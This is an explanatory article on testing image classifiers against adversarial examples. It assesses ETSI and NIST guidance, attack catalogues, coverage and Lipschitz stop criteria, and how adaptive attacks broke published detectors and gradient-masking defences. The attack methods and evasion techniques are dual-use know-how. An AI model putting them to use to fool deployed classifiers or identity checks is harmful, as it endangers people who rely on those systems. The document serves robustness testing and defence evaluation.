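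Square Attack needs more from the model than a label, because it uses the score for each class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe it as a random search that uses no gradients, so a defence that merely makes the gradients useless does not stop it. The quantity to minimise, as *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives it, is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

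L = f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′), over all classes k other than y

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a stop sign 0.7 for "stop" and 0.2 for "speed limit", so L = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The attack picks a square patch at a random position and changes its pixels by the full budget. If the scores become 0.6 and 0.3, L falls to 0.3 and the attack keeps the patch. If L rises, the attack discards the patch and tries another. Once L is below zero, the classifier's answer is wrong. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the patch size shrinks on a fixed schedule during the search.

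### The other fifteen methods

The ratings below are ETSI's, in the order computational efficiency, query efficiency and quality of examples.

| Method | Knowledge | How it works | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Full | Minimises distance plus loss with a general-purpose optimiser | low, low, medium |
| NewtonFool | Full | Lowers the probability of the original class step by step | high, medium, low |
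| Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack | Full | Repeatedly changes the input value with most influence on the label | low, medium, high |
| DeepFool | Full | Treats the decision boundary as flat, steps just across it and repeats | high, low, high |
| Shadow Attack | Full | Adds penalties to PGD that keep the change hard to notice | low, low, very high |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | Full | Refines DeepFool with restarts and steps back towards the original | high, medium, very high |
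| Spatial transformation | Full | Stretches parts of the image | low, low, high |
| Fast Feature Fool | Full | Builds one change for all images by overloading the network's layers | high, medium, high |
| Generative universal perturbations | Full | Trains a second network to produce one change for all images | low, low, high |
| Surrogate models | Zero | Trains a stand-in and attacks it with full knowledge | low, low, quality depends on the attack |
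| ZOO | Zero | Estimates the gradient one input value at a time | low, medium, high |
| SPSA | Zero | Estimates the gradient by changing all values at once | low, low, high |
| Rotation and translation | Zero | Tries different angles and shifts | high, low, high |
| GenAttack | Zero | Breeds altered images with a genetic algorithm | medium, low, medium |
| Universal perturbations | Zero | Accumulates DeepFool steps over many images | low, low, high |

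Zero-knowledge attacks such as ZOO can require many queries. To estimate the gradient for one input value, ZOO queries the model with that value slightly raised and slightly lowered, then divides the difference in output by the difference in input. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one full estimate would take 6,144 queries. ZOO therefore updates only some values at a time and works with a reduced version of the image.

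### Choosing an attack from the overview table

A tester can use the overview table to rule out methods. It lists the knowledge each attack requires, the norms it supports, and whether it can target a particular wrong label. For example, someone testing with an L0 budget can exclude FGSM, which works with L∞.

The ratings are harder to use. ETSI does not define "low", "medium" or "high", or report any measurements behind them. "Quality of examples" refers to how close the altered inputs are to the originals, so ratings for different norms are not directly comparable. The table contradicts the text in two places. It gives Square Attack low query efficiency, while the text calls it "a technique with high query efficiency". The evidence supports the text, since Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack improved query efficiency on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by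 a factor of 1.8 to 3 over the best comparable attack of the time. The table also rates the quality of SPSA's examples as high, although the text says they are often worse than those of other attacks.

For zero-knowledge testing, the table also does not distinguish attacks that need the model's scores from those that need only its labels. Square Attack, ZOO and GenAttack need scores. The boundary attack works with labels alone, as do rotation and translation if the tester tries many angles and shifts. By contrast, *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) treats label-only attacks as a separate category, which includes attacks through a surrogate model.

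The table's most important omission is reliability, the share of existing adversarial examples that an attack finds. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 pictures correctly, and 400 of them have an adversarial example within the budget, so its robust accuracy is 60%. An attack that finds 390 of these gives an accuracy under attack of 61%, while one that finds 200 gives 80%. The second attack makes the model look much safer, and a tester could not tell this from the table. ETSI mentions reliability only in its text on SPSA, which it says researchers consider "more reliable in finding adversarial samples".

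Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measured something close to the missing column. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on image classifiers and recorded the smallest successful change that each found for every picture. Nobody knows the true minimum, so they used the smallest change found by any of the attacks as the reference. An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference on every picture, and loses points when it needs larger changes or fails. These are some of the scores for L∞ attacks on five CIFAR-10 models:

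| Attack | ETSI's rating for quality | Score from Cinà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | low | 62.9% |
| Basic iterative method | medium | 94.6% |
| Auto-PGD | none of its own | 97.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | very high | 62.5% |
| DeepFool | high | 46.8% |

FGSM and Carlini-Wagner are at opposite ends of ETSI's scale but have nearly the same score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Carlini-Wagner, because Cinà and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 passes through the model, far fewer than Carlini-Wagner's inventors used. Its L2 version was in neither the top five nor the bottom five of the ranking. Still, a tester with limited computing time would choose better by picking the basic iterative method than by following ETSI's quality column. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner fooled the models on only 86.2% of pictures, further evidence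 that it does not always succeed.

An attack's score also depends on its implementation. Auto-PGD scored 97.5% in its best implementation and 77.5% in another software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which by default starts from five random points instead of one and so uses up the allowance sooner. On ImageNet with L∞ budgets, one version of Auto-PGD scored 97%, while its inventors' original code, which used a different loss, scored 39.1%. Testers should therefore report the library, loss and settings along with the attack's name. Cinà and colleagues did not score gradient-free attacks, so the boundary attack and Square Attack still lack a comparable rating.

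### Reusing adversarial examples

An adversarial example made for one model often works against another, even one with a different architecture or different training data, a property called transferability. ETSI lists several explanations from the research literature. Both models may rely on the same fragile patterns in the data, they may make errors in the same regions of input space, or their gradients may point in similar directions. Because transferability saves both attackers and testers effort, ETSI concludes that building a database of adversarial samples is "justifiable".

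How much a database reveals depends on the models behind it. Mądry and colleagues tested their defended CIFAR-10 model with examples made on other networks, using seven steps of PGD each time:

| Network used to make the examples | Accuracy of the defended model |
|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 87.3% |
| A copy trained on ordinary pictures | 86.0% |
| A separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
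| The defended model itself | 50.0% |

A database made on the ordinary copy would have missed nearly all of the weakness, lowering the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while a direct attack lowered it by 37.3. Undefended models are easier to test with stored examples. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of examples made on a defended one, while the defended network misclassified 19.6% of examples made on the ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner showed that a tester can make examples transfer better by continuing the search until the first model is highly confident in the wrong label, although this requires larger changes.

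A database is therefore a reasonable first check, but it cannot replace a direct attack.

ETSI gives another reason for caution in a note to its introduction on testing techniques. Testers have to make sure that nobody has designed the system to recognise the adversarial examples used in a test and pass "by bypassing normal operation". ETSI does not explain how to check this. Published collections are especially easy to defeat this way, because a developer who knows the examples could train a model on them or store the right answers. Examples generated after the developer has handed over the model would be much harder to recognise.

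### Newer attacks, other data and whole systems

ETSI TR 104 066 was published in 2024, but its newest reference is from 2021 and its newest sources for the attacks are from 2020. Its catalogue therefore lacks later methods such as ADBA and σ-zero. Cinà and colleagues ranked σ-zero, a 2024 attack that changes as few pixels as possible, first for L0 budgets on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A tester who wants a strong attack can start with the catalogue but should also look for a more recent comparison.

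Most of the methods are for images. ETSI notes that adversarial examples are possible for any kind of data, but several entries, such as rotation and spatial transformation, make sense only for images. Others could work on any numerical input if the tester finds a suitable measure of distance. None of the twenty is an attack on a language model through its prompts. Fuzzing is the only technique for which ETSI mentions text.

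The catalogue also covers only the machine-learning component. A separate ETSI report, TR 103 910, describes how to test machine-learning systems more generally and includes metrics for correctness and freedom from bias, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. In the stop-sign example, TR 104 066 would help a tester alter the picture after it has left the camera. But the car may resize each picture before classifying it, compare several frames, or check a map of stop signs. An attack that fools the classifier might therefore fail against the car, and a fault in another part might make the car miss a sign that the classifier reads correctly.

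## How ETSI decides whether a test has passed and when to stop testing

Besides generating altered inputs, the tester has to judge the model's answers and decide when to stop testing. ETSI defines a test case as passed if "no vulnerability has been detected" and failed if it has revealed one.

A pass therefore applies to one input and depends on how the tester produced it. The defended CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues was about ten percentage points more accurate under FGSM than under twenty steps of PGD. So for at least roughly one picture in ten, the FGSM version would pass and the PGD version would fail. A pass can also go out of date because, as ETSI points out, a system that keeps learning in use may later answer the same input differently.

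### Judging an answer when nobody knows the right one

A test oracle, which gives the verdict on each test case, is harder to build for AI systems than for ordinary software because, as ETSI puts it, "not all expected results are known a priori". Attack-based tests usually avoid this problem by assuming that the original label still applies to the altered input.

That assumption can fail when the alteration is large. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a study by Riccio and a co-author in which programs that generate test inputs frequently produced pictures whose original label was no longer correct. Some of the "failures" in such a test are therefore cases where the model labelled the altered picture correctly.

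For inputs without a reliable label, ETSI offers several substitutes. One is a statistical oracle, which gives a probability instead of a definite verdict and is useful when the tester knows how the data are distributed. If 5% of the signs along a road are stop signs, a classifier should find about 50 in 1,000 randomly chosen pictures of those signs, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it finds 90, something is almost certainly wrong. But if an attacker makes it misread 20 stop signs as speed limit signs and 20 speed limit signs as stop signs, the total stays the same and the oracle doesn't detect the attack.

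Differential and metamorphic testing can also supply the verdict. ETSI warns that the reference system, with which a differential test compares the model, has errors of its own, which can produce false alarms and missed faults. For a sign classifier, a metamorphic oracle could check that a slightly brighter picture gets the same label as the original. The oracles can disagree about the same altered picture of a stop sign:

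| Model's answer to the original | Model's answer to the altered picture | Reference's answer to the altered picture | True label | Differential | Metamorphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | speed limit | stop | fail | fail | fail |
| stop | speed limit | speed limit | fail | pass | fail |
| speed limit | speed limit | stop | fail | fail | pass |
| stop | stop | speed limit | pass | fail | pass |

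The case in the second row is a serious risk in attack-based testing because adversarial examples often transfer between models. A metamorphic oracle detects that case but misses the one in the third row, where the model was already wrong before the attack.

ETSI also lists a check for "not a number", the value some programming languages return when a calculation has no valid numerical result. The check finds numerical faults in the software, but it doesn't detect a wrong label that the model assigns with high confidence.

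### Counting active neurons

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. ETSI describes several equivalents for neural networks. The simplest is neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced. It is the share of neurons that the test inputs have activated, where a neuron is active if its output exceeds a threshold, such as 0.

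Take a network with four neurons and three test pictures:

| Neuron | Picture A | Picture B | Picture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, at least one picture activates each of neurons 1, 2 and 3, so neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%.

A tester who followed ETSI's wording would get a different figure, because both the text and the formula count only neurons that are active for all test inputs. Only neuron 1 meets that condition, which gives 25%. Picture A on its own gives 50%, so under this reading coverage would fall as the tester added pictures. ETSI seems to have copied the mistake from *DeepXplore*, whose formula has the same "for all" sign. The algorithm in that paper keeps a record of every neuron activated so far, so it counts a neuron if at least one input activates it.

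K-multisection neuron coverage is a finer measure. The tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the test inputs reach. Suppose the output of every neuron in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k = 4. The pictures reach three sections for neuron 1, three for neuron 2, two for neuron 3 and one for neuron 4. Coverage is 9 of 16 sections, or 56%.

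Other metrics count neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, or the neurons that are among the most active in their layer. Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's activations for a new input differ from those it produced in training. All these metrics measure how varied the tests are, and a tester can compute them without checking whether the network's answers are correct.

### The study behind ETSI's warning

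ETSI considers its metrics insufficient to make neural networks more robust and writes that they "should not be used solely". For this it relies on one study. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether models with higher coverage are also more robust:

1. They trained 25 image classifiers of 14 designs, 14 on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and 11 on CIFAR-10.
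2. They attacked each with FGSM, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack and Carlini-Wagner.
3. They retrained each classifier three times, adding the successful examples from a different attack each time. This gave 75 more models, for a total of 100.
4. They computed 25 metrics, including eight for coverage and two for robustness. The robustness metrics were the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change, and the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest change that could fool it.
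5. They compared the metrics using Kendall's τ, which is +1 if two metrics rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

The work took more than 6,100 hours of GPU computing. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (τ between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. At τ = −0.29, ignoring ties, the two metrics would rank about 36% of model pairs in the same order and the rest in opposite orders. The only positive correlation between a coverage metric and a robustness metric was for strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons whose activation exceeds the maximum seen in training. That correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

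Dong and colleagues also compared the models before and after retraining. Changes in coverage did not correlate with changes in robustness, apart from one negative correlation on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the coverage criteria may be too weak to distinguish robust models from fragile ones, because a few samples are enough to reach high neuron coverage.

The study supports ETSI's warning, but not all of it fits a tester's problem. In the first comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same test set on every model, which shows whether models with higher coverage are more robust. A tester wants to know whether a test set with higher coverage reveals more about one model. The retraining result is closer to practice. The correlations also varied between model families, and GoogLeNet models often gave opposite results to the others.

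Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how well two metrics, the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score, reflect actual robustness. ETSI still recommends both as stop criteria, in a clause whose metrics it says testers should not use alone.

### Later evidence on coverage

Later studies have mostly confirmed the negative result. Guo and colleagues found 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing published by May 2025, and describe the evidence linking coverage to model quality as generally discouraging. In one of these studies, Yan and colleagues found that adding inputs that raise coverage does not necessarily make a model more robust. In comparisons with a coverage-guided generator, the gradient-based attack PGD was better at finding errors. Li and colleagues had already concluded in 2019 that high-coverage test sets find errors largely because their inputs are adversarial.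 A tester looking for failures would therefore do better to use computing time for attacks than for raising neuron coverage.

Surprise coverage, which is based on surprise adequacy, has done better. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2024 study compared test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors the tests found, while metrics based on neuron outputs did not. Surprise coverage is therefore a reasonable aid for choosing test inputs, although finding more errors is not the same as predicting robustness.

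Newer metrics do not necessarily solve the stopping problem either. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a coverage measure should never fall when a tester adds tests, and that it needs a known maximum to serve as a stop criterion. Neural Coverage, a prominent metric from 2023, lacks both properties because it is based on the variance of neuron outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors of Neural Coverage propose ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. ETSI's "for all" version of neuron coverage can also fall when tests are added.

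### Robustness measures as stop criteria

ETSI proposes basing the stop criterion on measures of the model's robustness, "in conjunction with a goal to be specified before testing". It gives no target value for any of these measures, so two testers could follow the guidance and stop at very different points.

The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest λ for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

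holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. The three-pixel sign classifier from the FGSM example has a constant of 4 under L∞. Dividing its score of 0.3 by this constant gives 0.075, the change per pixel that an attack had to exceed to flip the answer.

ETSI writes that a network with a smaller constant could generally be considered more robust. That is only true if the scores stay on the same scale. If someone multiplies the classifier's weights and bias by ten, the constant rises to 40 and the score to 3, but the label still changes at 0.075. A target such as "λ below 10" therefore means little unless the tester also considers the margin, which is the distance between the score and the point where the label changes. A useless classifier that gives every picture identical scores would also meet that target, because its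 constant is zero.

The CLEVER score uses gradients at random points around an input to estimate a lower limit on the change needed to alter the model's label for it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that this estimate can be far too high when the model's gradients are useless, so a good score does not guarantee robustness.

Solvers check whether a model has local adversarial robustness at a single input, which means it returns the same label for every change to that input within the budget ε. If that label is also correct, the input counts towards the model's robust accuracy.

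Global adversarial robustness extends the idea to all inputs, but it can't require every label to stay the same. If someone gradually turns a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed limit sign, the label has to change somewhere, and the pictures on either side of that point are almost identical. ETSI's formula therefore requires that, for any two inputs within ε of each other, the model's outputs for each label differ by at most a stated tolerance. A network whose Lipschitz constant is λ meets this condition with a tolerance of λε. For the three-pixel classifier and ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.4.

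### Whether the Lipschitz constant depends on the number of layers

ETSI states in a note that the Lipschitz constant is "in general independent of the number of layers" and depends mainly on the weights. However, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants, and this bound can grow with the number of layers. If each layer has a constant of 2, meaning it can at most double a difference in its input, the bound is 4 for two layers and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten.

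The product of the layers' constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant. For example, one layer might double pixel A and halve pixel B, and the next might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, but together they leave the picture unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Adding layers also doesn't increase the product if every layer's constant is at most 1. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) designed networks to satisfy that condition.

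However, ETSI's note is misleading for ordinary networks. Cisse and colleagues, whom ETSI cites for its calculation rules, write that the constant "can grow exponentially" with depth. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments in which the weight norms that make up the product often rose well above 1 in every layer during training.

This growth makes the criterion hard to use. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general, according to *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026), so no known method is fast for every network. Testers can easily compute the product of the layers' constants instead, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this bound can be overly conservative. With a bound of 1,024 and a margin of 0.3, the guaranteed safe change is about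 0.0003 per pixel, less than a tenth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The network may be much more robust than the bound guarantees.

ETSI acknowledges that the calculation may require a lot of computation or be infeasible. Some models have no finite value to calculate. Luo and colleagues explain that standard self-attention, a central part of the transformer networks behind language models, has no global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. A tester would have to restrict the range of inputs before calculating one.

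### What an attack can contribute to the decision

These stop criteria concern all inputs, or all changes within a budget, but an attack tries only some of them. For example, a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If an L∞ budget allows each to move by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels in either direction, each has up to 17 possible values, and the number of permitted pictures has about 3,780 digits. A PGD attack with 100 steps from each of twenty starting points tries about 2,000 of these pictures.

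| Criterion | What an attack can show | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant below a target | Two inputs whose outputs differ too much | An upper bound computed from the weights |
| Local robustness | An adversarial example within the budget | A proof for that input |
| Global robustness | Two nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than the tolerance | A proof for all pairs of inputs |

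Linear models are an exception, because a failed FGSM attack proves that they are locally robust. For other networks, ETSI's catalogue of testing techniques contains no method that could prove this. ETSI takes its definition of local robustness from a paper on Reluplex, a solver that can prove such properties for some networks, but it cites the paper only for definitions. Dong and colleagues noted in 2019 that verification methods did not scale to the most advanced networks of the time, especially for global robustness.

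Suppose a tester sets the goal that at least 95% of 1,000 test pictures are correctly classified and locally robust at ε = 0.03. If the attack fools the model on 60 pictures, at most 940 can meet the condition, which is fewer than the 950 required, so the tester can stop. If the attack fools it on only 20, the goal is still possible, but the tester has not shown that any of the other 980 pictures is robust. More attacks could raise the number of pictures that fool the model above 50 and rule the goal out, but no number of unsuccessful attacks would show that the model meets it.

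A tester whose only method is attacks can set a different goal, such as at least 95% accuracy under a named attack with a fixed number of steps and restarts. The tester can measure this and stop when the run ends. But this goal is weaker than the criteria ETSI describes, and the tester's report should give the accuracy together with the attack, steps and restarts used.

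## Why NIST asks for adaptive attacks

A goal such as "95% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps" tells the developer in advance which attack the tester will run. The developer may then build a defence that stops this attack and few others, perhaps unintentionally. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have a history of testing defences against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them later. They therefore want developers to test defences against "strong adaptive attacks". An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat.

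### An attacker who knows the defence

Vassilev and colleagues sort evasion attacks by what the attacker knows. Black-box evasion, which has its own number in their index, is score-based if the attacker sees the model's scores and decision-based if the attacker sees only its labels. Gray-box attackers might know how a system turns raw data into features, or have data similar to its training data, without knowing its parameters.

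Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks broadly enough to include adaptive attacks. In an adaptive attack, the tester also states what the attacker knows about the mitigations. White-box access alone does not make a test adaptive, because a tester may have every parameter of a classifier and still run a standard attack that does not account for the filter in front of it.

An attacker with full knowledge can do everything a less informed attacker can, so if the best possible white-box attack fails, every black-box attack with the same budget fails too. Testing against this worst case means the developer doesn't have to guess how much real attackers will find out. But a tester can only run particular attacks, which may not include the best possible one. A particular white-box attack may do worse than a black-box attack, often because of gradient masking.

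### How rounding can hide a weakness

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. The three-pixel sign classifier, with weights (2, −1, 1) and bias −0.6, can show how this happens. It scored the picture (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) at 0.3, meaning "stop", and FGSM with ε = 0.1 flipped the label.

Suppose the developer now rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. The original pixels are already tenths, so the score is still 0.3. If an attacker changes a pixel by 0.01, the rounding undoes the change and the score stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM returns the original picture whatever the value of ε. PGD does the same if it starts from the original. A tester who ran both attacks would report that the defence had stopped them.

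The adversarial example still exists, however. The values in (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) are already tenths, so rounding leaves the picture unchanged and it scores −0.1. Rounding even makes the classifier more fragile here. With ε = 0.06, an attacker can submit (0.44, 0.26, 0.04). This scores 0.06 without rounding, which still means "stop", but rounding turns it into (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) and flips the label.

| | Without rounding | With rounding |
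|---|---|---|
| Change per pixel that flips the label | just over 0.075 | just over 0.05 |
| Result of FGSM at ε = 0.1 | the label flips | the picture does not change |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a way around such a step. Their attack uses the real rounding when it runs the model forwards. To compute the gradient backwards, it treats the rounding as leaving the picture unchanged, which is nearly true. In the example, this restores the gradient of the original classifier, and a single step with ε = 0.1 finds (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). The attacker has to know about the rounding to do this.

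Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

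The rounding classifier shows the fifth sign, since FGSM fails at every ε. It also shows the fourth, since a random picture within ε = 0.1 of the original has a 1 in 64 chance of flipping the label. About 1,560 of 100,000 random pictures would therefore be adversarial examples. Random sampling works this well only because the picture has three pixels. Testers can check for all five signs with standard tools, but Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking.

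### Ten detectors

Vassilev and colleagues cite three sets of experiments in which researchers defeated large numbers of published defences. In the earliest, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten methods for detecting adversarial examples so that a system can reject them. They considered three attackers:

1. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know about the detector and attacks the unprotected classifier.
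2. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters.
3. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its developer trained it, but has no access to it.

"Zero knowledge" here means the attacker does not know about the detector. ETSI uses the same phrase for an attacker who can only query the model.

Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their inventors believed. The perfect-knowledge attacker defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

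Grosse and colleagues built a detector by retraining a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the examples made by an attacker who was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained classifier directly and succeeded every time. The changes they needed were only about 10% larger, with an average L2 distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05.

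Knowing about a defence is not always enough to defeat it. Feinman and colleagues proposed running a network many times with some neurons switched off at random, and treating disagreement between the runs as a sign of attack. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and detector into one function and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60% of their examples. A tester who stopped there would have credited the defence with a partial success. Carlini and Wagner then found that their loss was unsuitable for gradient descent and replaced it with an average over several random versions of the network. The new attack fooled the defence 98% of the time. It had to change images of digits by an average distance of 3.68, which is close to what people can notice, and they considered this the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken.

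Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the false positive rate alongside any detection rate. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the extra-class approach could detect 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures, a false positive rate few products could tolerate. Its inventors had made no claims about its performance on CIFAR-10.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine claimed robustness against white-box attacks, but none provided a mathematical proof. The researchers kept to the threat model in each paper, so the inventors could not object that the new attacker had a larger budget. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed for those seven broke six completely and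 one partially.

The masking had three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Some defences used operations without a useful gradient, as in the rounding example. The attacker replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Others changed the input or the network at random, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random versions.
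- A few passed the input through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The attacker restates the search in different variables to avoid differentiating through the long computation.

On CIFAR-10, attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.031 (an L∞ limit of about 8 out of 255 brightness levels) reduced the accuracy of four defences to between 0% and 9%. The partially broken defence, which protected a classifier of handwritten digits, still had 55% accuracy.

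Some defences withstood adaptive attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues still had 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% they had measured with twenty steps of PGD. Athalye and colleagues found no reason to doubt the original claims and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already checked for signs of masking. An adaptive attack can therefore support a developer's figure, provided the developer tested the model thoroughly.

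### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

After these results, researchers began to test their defences adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although the developers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Under the new attacks, most of the defended models were no more accurate than an undefended model. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences accepted that the attacks worked.

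The inventors' own attacks had failed for several reasons. Many inventors reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some chose a loss function that did not measure the attacker's success, so even optimising it perfectly would not necessarily have produced an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

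Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for all published defences. But they reported every defence they selected, and each had passed review at a competitive conference.

This result makes a testing standard hard to write. Most of the thirteen defences would have met a clause that only required developers to run an adaptive attack. Naming one algorithm would not solve the problem either, because Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy worked against all thirteen and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A standard could instead call for a record of what testers tried, including failed attacks and what they changed afterwards. Tramèr and colleagues published such a record for each defence, because earlier papers had usually shown only the final, successful attack.

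*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks keep breaking new defences, and that no defence is yet satisfactory across the attacks that matter in practice.

Vassilev and colleagues consider three approaches resilient so far: adversarial training, formal verification, and randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. All three reduce accuracy or increase computing time.

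### Why results are hard to compare

In section 4.1.3, on evaluation, Vassilev and colleagues complain that published results are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. The 2018 experiments illustrate the problem. One surviving defence had 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, while another had 15% at ε = 0.015. The second looks much worse because its accuracy was lower even with a smaller perturbation limit. The digit classifier's 55% accuracy cannot be ranked against either, because classifying digits is an easier task and its perturbation limit used the L2 norm. Vassilev and colleagues want standardised benchmarks to replace such comparisons.

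Vassilev and colleagues also argue that a mitigation has to withstand unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. Because a test cannot include an unknown attack, they ask researchers who propose a mitigation to try to break it themselves as the nearest substitute. They admit that this is often difficult and time-consuming. The thirteen defences of 2020 suggest that it is not enough, since an outside team found weaknesses that almost all of the inventors had missed. Inventors have little to gain from breaking their own work, so an independent tester with access to the model would provide stronger evidence.

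A third difficulty is that robustness often comes at the expense of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such qualities together and plotting the results on one chart. Suppose three defended models have these results:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% |
| B | 87% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 45% |

Model C is worse than B on both measures, so neither measure gives a reason to choose it over B. Buyers can't choose between A and B from the chart alone, because the choice depends on what they need.

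Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise in a benchmark, which uses the same test for every model, because they have to be tailored to each defence. One compromise is to fix the data, norm, budget and metric but let testers choose the attack. Each model's score would then be its accuracy under the strongest attack anyone had found. A model that few people had tried to break would still score higher than it should.

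### Stored examples or new attacks

The database of adversarial samples that ETSI considers justifiable has advantages. Two laboratories that run the same stored images on the same model should get the same result. The test is easy enough to repeat after every software update and does not require expertise in attacks. An adaptive test takes skilled work, and two teams may get different results. It can also depend on the developer's cooperation. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because the inventors did not release their code, even on request.

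The main argument for adaptive tests is that attackers respond to defences. Grosse and colleagues' detector would have scored about 98.5% on a stored set of examples made without knowledge of it, although a direct attack always succeeded. ETSI's precaution against systems designed to recognise the test examples would not have helped, because Grosse and colleagues built the recognition openly, as a defence, and it was part of the system's normal operation.

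Some real attackers work hard to fool identity checks, though critics can argue that few go to such lengths. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity verification service, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the system, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

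These cases are good evidence against relying only on gradient attacks limited to tiny perturbations, which would not include a wig. They are much weaker evidence against adaptive testing, because someone who puts on a wig to get past a face check is adapting to a particular defence, even without using any mathematics.

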